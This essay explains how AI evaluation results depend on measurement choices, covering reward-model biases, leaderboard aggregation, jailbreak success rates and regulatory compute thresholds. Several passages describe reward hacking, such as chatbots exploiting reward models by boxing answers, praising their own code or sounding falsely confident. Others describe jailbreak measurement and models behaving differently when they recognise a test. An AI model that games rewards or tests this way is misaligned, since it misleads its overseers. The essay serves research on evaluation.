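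A chatbot could make only some of the 28 changes. The cipher and the jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model ignore its rules) alter the prompt, which the user writes, and a reward model may fail on the cipher simply because it can't decode it. But a chatbot can easily box its answer or praise its own code in a comment. It also needs only a higher score, not a change in ranking. Wu and colleagues found that scores often changed a lot even when the ranking stayed the same, so they describe their accuracy results as a lower bound on the problem.

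### Scoring paraphrases alike

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. If people gave answer *y* the score *s*, and *y′* is a paraphrase of *y*, training minimises

(*r*(*y*) − *s*)² + 10 × (*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*))².

The first term pulls the reward towards the human score, and the second penalises any gap between the two versions.

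| Type of item | Original items, standard → new | Rewritten items, standard → new |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% |

The new model was more accurate than the standard one on rewritten items in three of four categories, but less accurate on the original items in all four. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from shortcuts like the box, in which case losing it does no harm. Safety got worse on both original and rewritten items, perhaps because the training data contained no examples aimed at safety. Much of the improvement was on changes the model had never trained on. In hard chat, paraphrasing lowered the standard model's accuracy by 6.6 points and the new model's by 6.4, while the average drop from the other changes shrank from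 17.1 points to 8.9.

Wu and colleagues then used both reward models to choose the best of 64 responses from a chatbot, and fine-tuned the chatbot on the chosen responses. An AI judge preferred the results from the new reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. When they kept only pairs of nearly equal length, the new model's results won 58% and 57% of comparisons in two tests of selection, and 52% after fine-tuning. Each figure comes from only 100 to 250 pairs, so 52% could easily be chance. The judge was also the language model that wrote the training paraphrases, so it may share their style.

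### Why a reward model needs sensitivity too

A reward model could reduce the paraphrase penalty to zero by giving every answer the same score, but it would then be useless for telling good answers from bad ones.

Training only on differences in quality has the opposite weakness. Suppose a reward model scores an answer as *a* × correctness + *b* × length, where correctness is 0 or 1 and length is in hundreds of words. In the training data, the correct answer is 100 words longer than the wrong one and should score 2 points more, so *a* + *b* must equal 2. Setting *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 works, but so does *a* = 0 and *b* = 2, which rewards only length. Adding a pair of equally good answers of different lengths, labeled a tie, forces *b* to be 0, and the first pair then forces *a* to be 2. With only the tie, *a* could be 0, and the model would ignore correctness.

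*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces CROME, a method that trains a reward model on pairs where one answer is better and pairs that should tie. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to improve or damage one of them. The reward model learns to score the better version higher. A rewrite often changes other things too, since a clearer answer may also be longer. CROME therefore shows the reward model the same two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie, because neither answers it. A reward model that scores longer answers higher can't reproduce this tie.

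This method doesn't require anyone to list the irrelevant features in advance, but a person or a model still has to decide which qualities matter.

A reward model built on Gemma-2-9B averaged 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench when trained with CROME, compared with 81.2% with ordinary training and 82.5% with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. Accuracy on safety was 87.1% with CROME and 74.7% with RRM, and accuracy on reasoning was 94.4% and 87.3%. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average gain was smaller, at 1.1 points, and accuracy on hard chat fell by 3.1 points.

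Srivastava and colleagues also rebuilt 23 of the reWordBench changes, and CROME again scored higher than RRM. CROME lost 19.8% of its RewardBench accuracy on the rewritten items, while RRM lost 21.5%. Most of CROME's lead on these items therefore comes from its higher starting accuracy, and only a little from its smaller loss.

Adding ties of any kind improved average results over training only on pairs that differ in quality. Every version compared included those quality pairs, so the results support adding ties but don't show whether the quality pairs are also needed.

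CROME also chose better responses than an ordinary reward model, according to a GPT-4 judge. It won 28% of comparisons and lost 14% when each reward model chose from 4 responses, and won 45% and lost 22% when each chose from 32. The ratio of wins to losses stayed at about two to one. It should have risen if the ordinary reward model's faults mattered more when there were more responses to choose from, but that rise may only appear with more than 32.

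A test can also require both properties at once. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should exceed the spread among the right answers. A model that gives every answer the same score fails the first requirement, and one that strongly prefers "red" to "green" can fail the second. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) shows why a developer should measure both properties. It found that some models that judge a robot's performance from images are accurate on average but change their verdict when the instruction is reworded, while others give the same verdict but are consistently wrong.

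### Length and confidence

Before 2025, the best-documented fault in reward models was a preference for long answers. Newer models often have the reverse fault. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested an older reward model and four newer ones on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). The older model's scores barely distinguished correct from wrong answers when the lengths were similar, but it usually scored the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several of the newer models scored the correct answer above the wrong one less often when the correct answer was padded. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length and apparently overcorrected.

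All five models also penalised expressions of doubt. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. They often scored a confident wrong answer above a hesitant correct one, although a reward model may reasonably prefer the more direct answer when both are correct. They also scored wrong answers higher when the answers expressed no doubt, so a chatbot can gain reward by sounding certain even when its answer is likely to be wrong.

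AI judges vary more. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested answers that were padded without adding content and answers that were cut until they were incomplete. Three judges, including a Llama model, favoured padded answers, a Claude judge slightly favoured shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. All of them picked the complete answer over the incomplete one at least 88% of the time, so GPT-4o was not simply ignoring length. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in any of 21 judges on one benchmark, but warns against extending the result to other tasks and instructions.

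The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount of reward per word. Fein and colleagues instead edit the reward model's internal state, a long list of numbers that it computes just before the score. They average the states for padded answers and for concise ones, and the difference between the averages gives a direction **p** associated with padding. If **h** is the state for a new answer and **p** has length 1, they replace **h** with

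**h** − (**p** · **h**)**p**,

which removes the part of the state that lies along **p**. The method needs few examples and no retraining. It narrowed the gap between padded and concise answers, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 went from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The edit worked less well on agreement with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a reward model could otherwise judge correctly, the five models favoured the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement also reduced agreement with users who were right. The reward models seem to represent agreeing and being correct in overlapping ways, so removing a single direction can't separate them.

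### Is style part of quality?

A reward model that ignored layout and tone would miss real differences in quality. Numbered steps help someone following a recipe, and an expert may want technical terms. A change of style is an improvement if it helps the reader; otherwise it is only a change that an optimizer can make easily.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared models' preferences with people's on pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Reward models favoured the answer with list formatting 89.5% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, so list formatting does seem to matter to readers. For jargon and vagueness, however, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half the pairs. AI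 judges chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

The training data partly explains these results. In a sample of that data, when only one answer contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time. A small imbalance like this may reflect some other difference between the answers, but a reward model can learn a rule that favors jargon and apply it much too strongly.

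Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models by adding each feature to rejected answers and training on the new pairs. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The added feature always appeared in the losing answer, so the training taught the reward models to penalise it. Training on ties, as in CROME, would have taught them to ignore it. Even ties would be wrong for lists, because readers often prefer answers that use them.

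Public chatbot rankings have the same problem. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for one, and the site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a ranking. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (August 2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang asked whether style explained why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. Controlling for length and formatting changed the order of the models.

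The correction adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + *g* × (style of A − style of B).

The votes determine both *g* and the strengths. Suppose chatbot A beats B in 60% of votes, a log-odds of 0.41, and A's extra length accounts for 0.30 of that. The remaining 0.11 means A would win 53% of votes at equal length. Later, Arena's *Sentiment Control* added controls for emojis and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* described a ranking that also adjusts for loading time.

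The raw ranking predicts which answer people will choose, while the corrected ranking estimates which they would choose if the styles matched. The corrected ranking can underrate a thorough chatbot. If thorough answers tend to be longer, the formula attributes some of the value of their content to length and removes it.

Another approach is to test only cases where style and preference conflict. *BiasReducer* (2026) selects pairs from Chatbot Arena in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, but the voter chose the shorter one. A reward model that relies on length does badly on these pairs, but one that always picked the shorter answer would score 100%, so the test can't detect the overcorrection that Fein and colleagues found.

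### Which faults does training exploit?

A reward model may have a fault that a chatbot never exploits. The chatbot might rarely produce the kind of answer that triggers it, or might have easier ways to gain reward.

Reward models that score well on tests also tend to select better responses. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. Fein and colleagues found that correcting reward models for length also helped selection. When choosing from 64 responses, four of the five corrected models picked better answers than their uncorrected versions, in a comparison that adjusts for length.

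Test scores are much less useful for predicting how well a reward model will work in training. Malik and colleagues trained a chatbot with each of 17 reward models. Those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good chatbots, as long as their starting model and training prompts were similar to the chatbot's. Some of the highest-scoring reward models, which came from a different starting model, often failed to improve the chatbot at all. A likely reason, given in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), is that benchmarks use a fixed set of answers, while training uses the chatbot's own.

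In one experiment, a reward model's fault stayed harmless until the researchers added a length penalty. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama chatbot with one of the reward models that penalise doubt. Training without a length penalty left the chatbot's stated confidence at its original level. The researchers then subtracted up to 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens.

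| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only accuracy and length would have considered the correction a success. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty shifted training pressure from length to confidence. Expressing doubt also adds words, so the penalty discourages it directly, and the experiment doesn't show how much the reward model's tendency to score doubt lower contributed.

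Penalizing one feature of an answer does not always shift the features correlated with it. In 14,375 answers to people describing personal conflicts, Lamparth and colleagues found that answers siding with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the others, which suggests that a length penalty could encourage flattery. But in their training runs, a measure of flattery did not change significantly.

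They also tested a published correction that removes the overall relation between length and reward. It reduced the average correlation across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But within individual prompts, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their original length preference in either direction. The correlation across all prompts is a poor target because it depends on where each prompt's scores are zeroed, which is arbitrary and doesn't affect which answers training favours.

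Testing a reward model on a fixed set of answers can't fully establish whether a correction to it works. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction to the same reward model can succeed with one starting chatbot and fail with another, even when every measure computed from a fixed test set is identical. Suppose we apply the same length penalty to two chatbots. The first writes short answers that are as careful as its long ones, so the penalty only makes it briefer. The second writes short answers that are mostly overconfident, so the penalty makes it overconfident. The reward model's test results are the same in both cases because they don't depend on the chatbot.

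To check whether a correction removed a bias or only moved it, a developer can use the corrected reward model to train the chatbot or select among its answers. The developer then measures both quality and the features the correction was not meant to change. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on such corrections. Twelve reported that quality improved after optimization without showing what happened to the other features, and none of the 30 reported everything needed to show that a bias had been removed.

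## When do benchmark comparisons and safety thresholds depend on arbitrary choices?

A chatbot's developer usually wants to know whether it is better than its rivals, and a regulator may want to know whether it is dangerous. Both have to reduce many test results to one number or decision, which involves choices that have nothing to do with the chatbot, such as which rival serves as the reference or how many attempts make up a test. Sometimes an equally reasonable choice would reverse the result.

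### Averaging over tasks

Suppose system A takes 2 seconds on one task and 8 seconds on another, while system B takes 4 seconds on each. An evaluator who uses B as the reference divides A's times by B's and gets 0.5 and 2. The average is 1.25, so A looks 25% slower than B. If the evaluator uses A as the reference instead, B's ratios are 2 and 0.5. The average is again 1.25, so B looks 25% slower than A.

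Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the geometric mean for results like these. The geometric mean of 0.5 and 2 is √(0.5 × 2) = 1 whichever system is the reference, so the two systems rank equal. Changing the reference rescales the times on each task by a different factor, much as changing the unit does. The same problem arises when merging scores from judges who each use their own unit, where only the geometric mean gives a meaningful order.

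But A needs 10 seconds to finish both tasks and B needs 8. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the ultimate measure of a computer's speed is the time it takes to do a given amount of work. He wrote that by this standard the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". He took an example from Fleming and Wallace's article, in which one program makes up 60% of the workload and a second makes up the other 40%. Processor X takes 20 and 40 seconds on the two programs, Y takes 10 and 80, and Z takes 40 and 20. The weighted average times are 28, 38 and 32 seconds, so Y is the slowest. The weighted geometric means are 26.4, 23.0 and 30.3, which would make Y the fastest.

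Smith proposes adding the times before dividing by a reference. In the opening example, A then takes 1.25 times as long as B, and B takes 0.8 times as long as A, so the two comparisons agree.

Ranking computers by mean speed can reverse their ranking by time, as in the earlier example of two teams covering 12 kilometres. In one of Smith's cases, a computer with ten times the mean speed of another takes 25 times as long to finish the same two programs. The harmonic mean of the speeds, which is total operations divided by total time when the programs are of equal size, ranks the two computers correctly.

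Smith has the better argument when the tasks share a unit and the evaluator knows the workload. The workload matters because A finishes sooner than B if users run the first task more than twice as often as the second. Tasks in AI benchmarks seldom share a unit. A suite may combine accuracy in mathematics with ratings of written summaries, which can't be added together the way running times can.

The geometric mean also changes which tasks a developer gains most from optimizing. Halving A's time on either the 2-second task or the 8-second task improves its geometric mean by the same amount, although the first saves one second and the second saves four. If short tasks are easier to speed up, a developer competing on the geometric mean will optimize those first.

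### Adding a third model

An evaluator can avoid mixing units by counting only wins. On each task, a model's win rate is the share of the other models it beats, and the evaluator averages these shares over tasks. However, the result depends on which other models are included. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) gives the scores in the table below. The last column extends its example by adding a second copy of the weakest model.

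| Model | Scores on three tasks | Win rate, P and Q only | With R added | With two copies of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10, 10, 10 | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Q | 12, 12, 8 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| R | 9, 9, 9 | – | 17% | 11% |

P and Q have the same scores as before. But P beats R on every task, so each of its two losses to Q now counts as only half a loss, while Q loses to both P and R on the third task. If the leaderboard accepts all submissions, P's developer can take first place with very little effort by entering two weak models.

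The same source shows that grouping datasets differently can also change the ranking. If one model wins the first two of four datasets and another wins the last two, they tie. Merging the first two datasets into one category gives the second model two wins out of three. Leaving out a result can also raise a model's average. A model with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 averages 0.6, or 0.9 without the last result.

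Stanford's HELM, a widely used suite of language-model tests, originally ranked models by mean win rate because its tests use different metrics. In 2025, its Capabilities leaderboard switched to the mean score, partly because a model's win rate depends on which other models are included. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports this history and gives a reason for caution about the change. It examines how many tasks in a suite a developer would have to include in a model's training data to rank that model first, assuming that training on a task produces a perfect score on it. The table shows this number for the median model.

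| Ranking rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Some arithmetic suggests why win rates are harder to rig than average scores. Suppose a model scores 50% on every task and the leader scores 70%. Training on a task raises the model's score there to 100%, 30 points above the leader, which helps offset the tasks where it still trails. The model can therefore match the leader's average by training on 40% of the tasks. Now suppose the model beats half the field on every task and the leader beats 95%. Training on a task raises the model's win rate there to 100%, only 5 points above the leader, so it must train on 90% of the tasks to match the leader's average win rate.

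Strong models need far less training than weaker ones to reach the top under any scoring rule. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 1% of models could do so by training on five or fewer tasks under the mean score, and about 0.5% under the mean win rate. These figures assume that a model scores perfectly on every task it trains on, which makes cheating look easier than it is, since leaked data often helps only partly and can harm performance elsewhere.

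So mean win rate holds up better when developers train on the test and worse when they can enter extra models. Pairwise majority ranks one model above another if it does at least as well on half the tasks, so other models can't affect the comparison. However, it can produce a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Gordienko and colleagues found no circle at the top of either suite, because one model in each beat every other by majority. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no way of merging rankings has every desirable property for every possible pattern of rankings. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for restrictions on the patterns under which a good rule exists.

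The choice of ranking rule may not matter when the rules use the same record of wins and losses. *DashArena* (2026), which compares eight models on building interactive dashboards, got the same order from the Bradley–Terry model, from a similar model with a normal curve in place of the logistic one, and from plain win rates. *GENSTRAT* (2026), which has models play strategic games for chips, found a correlation of only 0.77 between a ranking by winning margins and a ranking by wins alone, because counting wins favours models that often win by a little. The models had been told to maximise their expected chips, so here the margins better measure what they were asked to do.

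### Ability scores and sudden jumps

Psychologists who design exams have another way to compare people who answered different questions. In item response theory, each test-taker has an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, both estimated from the answers. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is σ(θ − δ), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a test-taker and a question in place of two responses.

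Suppose three successive versions of a chatbot have abilities θ of 0, 1 and 2, so that the two steps are equal. An analyst could instead report *a* = e^θ and *d* = e^δ, and write the probability of success as *a*/(*a* + *d*). Every prediction stays the same, but the abilities become 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and the second step is now almost three times as large as the first. Any other increasing function would also work if the analyst rewrote the formula to match. The data therefore determine the order of the abilities and the chance of success on each question, but the steps are equal only because the analyst chose a formula that uses the difference θ − δ.

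The justification for that preference is that, if the Rasch model holds, each step from 0 to 1 to 2 multiplies the odds of success on every question by the same factor, about 2.7. The odds change by that factor however the analyst labels the abilities. So instead of saying that progress was steady, an evaluator can say that each step multiplied the odds equally, but only for tests that fit the model.

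*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends an extended Rasch model when judges score answers on a scale such as 1 to 10. The model adds a term for how strict each judge is and allows the steps between scores to be unequal. A leaderboard that averages the scores can reverse the order of two systems, and collecting more scores does not fix this.

The choice of scale is also central to a dispute about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. Researchers had noticed that on some tasks small models fail almost completely, but success rates rise sharply beyond a certain model size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the metric. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right independently with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right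 with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 98% | 82% |

The left column rises in fairly even steps and then slows down, while the right column barely moves before it jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the reported jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two metrics. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only when the right option gets the highest probability. When they scored arithmetic by the number of wrong symbols instead, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly. The researchers also produced sudden jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a stricter metric.

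Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 paper that made these jumps well known, replied that the strict metric is often the one people care about. Someone who asks for a sum has no use for an answer with only most of its digits right. The point is stronger for dangerous tasks, because if an attack needs ten successful steps in a row, the right-hand column measures the risk.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave a different reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. They found that on several tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until prediction reached a certain quality, even under metrics that give credit for small improvements.

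A flat stretch is better evidence for a real threshold than a steep curve. Changing the scale in a way that keeps the order, such as moving from the *p* column to the *p*¹⁰ column in the table, can freely change how steep a curve looks. It can't create or remove a flat stretch, because two models that are exactly equal on one scale are equal on every increasing relabelling of it. It is hard to show that the stretch is really flat, though, because a small test cannot distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from zero.

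### Scales of demand

Another drawback of item response theory for AI is that its estimates depend on which systems took the test, and those systems change every few months. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, propose scales defined without reference to other systems. They wrote 18 rubrics for rating how much a question demands of, for example, logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of natural science. Each rubric runs from level 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

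A model's ability on one scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that don't demand a higher level on any other scale. For natural science, Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3. Its average accuracy on those questions is 62%, but Zhou and colleagues note that repeating the 699 hardest ones 500 times would push the average below 40%. The ability would still be 4.3 because the success rate at each level wouldn't change. The measure therefore survives one of the simplest ways to change a score, which is to fill the test with hard or easy questions.

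The scales may not have a fixed unit. The rubrics put questions in order, but an ability score of 4.3 is meaningful only if the step from level 4 to level 5 has a definite size. As a rule of thumb, each level was meant to cut the share of the world's population who could answer correctly by a factor of ten. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, checked this against results from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS. The factor was about 32 for volume (how long a task takes), 17 for attention, 6.7 for metacognition, 5.1 for knowledge, and close to 1 for comprehension and for spatial reasoning.

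Romero and colleagues regard the knowledge scale as well calibrated, but the gap between its factor of 5.1 per level and attention's factor of 17 compounds. Over four levels, the share of people who succeed falls by a factor of about 680 in knowledge and about 84,000 in attention. A model at level 4 on both scales is therefore much further beyond most people in attention than in knowledge. A factor near 1 is a more basic problem because it means that questions at higher levels were hardly any harder for people. For understanding other minds, the questions even got easier as the level rose, though there were few at the top levels.

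These factors are uncertain. Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate the world's success rate on each question from the known rate of a particular group. They tested this method by having the models estimate a full sample's results from a subgroup's. On one set of reasoning tests, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 points when the subgroup's rate was used unchanged. On TIMSS, the adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse. The errors were 12 to 16 points, and the estimates correlated at only 0.5 to 0.7 with the true rates, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted rates.

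A score on the demand scales does not depend on the other models tested or on the mix of questions, but a difference of one level does not yet mean the same thing on every scale. Scales based on human working time have a unit. Romero and colleagues cite METR's measure, which rates a model by how long a person would need for the tasks it can complete. "Twice as long" means the same whether time is measured in minutes or hours, although the measure depends on whose times are used.

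### How many attempts?

A safety threshold turns a metric into a decision, for example that a company must not release a model if attackers succeed more than 5% of the time. The metric only has to put models in the right order. Rescaling it with any increasing function leaves the decisions unchanged if the threshold is converted too, just as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour can be restated as 31 miles an hour. Perrier hopes that a measurement theory for AI would let regulators base licensing thresholds on validated measures, as other industries do. Most problems with such thresholds come from the conditions of measurement.

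The number of attempts is the simplest condition. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* each time, independently, at least one of *K* attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt and about 63% for 100. To keep that chance below 5% over 100 attempts, the success rate per attempt must be about 0.05% or lower. A 5% limit that doesn't specify the number of attempts could therefore allow a rate of either 5% or 0.05% per attempt, and an attacker can often try again with almost no effort.

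*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines how researchers compare jailbreaks. An earlier study had reported that one method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and another, GCG, on 31%. But its researchers sampled 392 responses to each request for Generation Exploitation and used a scoring model to pick the most promising, while for GCG they took a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging one medical treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival.

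They then sent 160 plain requests, without a jailbreak, to the chat version of Llama 2 7B. They sent each request 50 times at a high temperature, which makes responses more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 responses complied. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, which used a somewhat different judge, the best scored 88% on that model and most scored below 60%.

An average single-attempt rate isn't enough to calculate a many-attempt rate with the formula. Suppose system C always complies with 2 harmful requests out of 100 and never with the others, while system D has a 1% chance of complying with any given request on each attempt. With one attempt per request, D looks safer, at 1% against 2%. With 100 independent attempts per request, C stays at 2% and D reaches 63%. Unlike a change of unit, a change in the number of attempts can reverse the order of two systems.

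Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in their data. As they raised the temperature, the average success rate per attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts kept rising. More requests had gone from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

The score also depends on which requests are included. The 160 requests were supposed to violate the providers' rules, but some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests in the political category, Chouldechova and colleagues judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. A model that answers acceptable questions gets a worse score without being any more dangerous. A developer can also improve the score by adding crude requests that every model refuses. If attackers succeed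 on 8 of 100 requests, adding 100 of these lowers the success rate to 4%.

The judge adds its own error. If it recognises a fraction *t* of the true successes and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the failures, then a true success rate α produces an expected measured rate of

*t*α + *f*(1 − α).

Suppose two systems each give harmful responses 50% of the time, and a judge is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge flags 76% of the first system's harmful responses (*t*) and 16% of its safe ones (*f*), the measured rate is 46%. If *t* = 90% and *f* = 30% on the second system, the measured rate is 60%. The measured rates differ by 14 points even though the systems are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both. In one reported case, the judges used to evaluate an attack often misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made that mistake with other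 models.

### Capability thresholds

Several AI companies have published frameworks that base their precautions on a new model's abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk at a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year keeps the baseline from rising as stronger models are released. If the baseline were today's tools, a new model could stay below the threshold because it added little to the models already on the market.

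A company has to test for such an ability indirectly, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. Suppose an agent breaks into a test network in 5% of its attempts. Testers who run it once will probably see it fail, but if they run it ten times, they have a 40% chance of seeing at least one success. The relevant number depends on the threat. A thief needs to get in only once, but someone following a model's instructions for a dangerous experiment may have no way to tell which of ten answers is right.

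Tools and prompting can matter as much as the number of attempts. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques such as giving a model a web browser, improving its prompts or having it choose among several answers in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*. They expressed each gain as the increase in training computation that would have had the same effect. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase, although fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computation used in the original training.

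Developers choose the conditions of a test, but users can later run the model under different ones. A developer who would rather stay below a threshold therefore has a reason to test with few attempts, plain prompts and a short time limit, even without meaning to deceive anyone. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 partly addressed this problem by requiring a new assessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated, even if the company had trained no new model.

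### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers have mostly based their thresholds on training computation. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations poses systemic risk, and places extra duties on its provider. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. Its heaviest duties fall on developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million, so a developer could not avoid them by moving the training to a subsidiary. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations exceeds the European threshold but not the Californian one.

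Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the European threshold. A model with 120 billion parameters trained on the same data needs about 1.08 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold, though there is little reason to expect it to be much more dangerous.

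Training computation is a count, so it has no arbitrary unit or zero, but it is only a proxy for what a model can do. The table applies the working test to all three kinds of threshold and shows what happens to each number when someone makes a choice that takes little effort.

| Inexpensive choice | Attack success rate | Result of a capability test | Counted training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
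| More attempts | Rises | Rises if one success is enough | No change |
| Tools or better prompts | Usually rises if attackers have them | Usually rises | No change |
| More computation at run time | Can move either way | Usually rises | No change |
| Distilling a strong model into a small one | Depends on the small model's safety training | Can stay close to the strong model's | Can fall far below the strong model's |

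The count of training operations in the last column fails as a measure in two ways. Extra attempts, tools and run-time computation make a system more capable without changing the count. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ operations and given good tools could perform on some tasks like one trained with 2 × 10²⁵. Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, lowers the count while preserving much of the ability, so it is the more useful of the two for a developer who wants to stay under the threshold.

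The AI Act's recitals partly account for distillation by counting the computation used to generate synthetic training data, but that computation is usually small. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a teacher with a trillion parameters can generate 100 billion tokens with 2 × 10²³ operations, or 2% of the threshold. Training the teacher may have taken hundreds of times as much computation, which the recitals do not mention. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed distillation directly, by also covering any model distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million. The governor signed the act that December, after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

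The level of ability that corresponds to a fixed compute threshold changes over time, even if no developer tries to avoid the threshold. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations today would take 5 × 10²⁴ in two years, and a new model with that ability would fall below the European threshold instead of above it.

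Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this criticism. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training computation is still the best first filter. Developers can estimate it before there is a model to test, and outsiders can check it against records of chips and electricity. Training runs that use more computation also cost more, so a high threshold doesn't affect small companies and universities. They recommend using computation to decide which models to examine more closely, but not as the sole basis for deciding which precautions a model needs.

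The AI Act roughly follows this plan. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of users, and it can change the threshold as technology improves.

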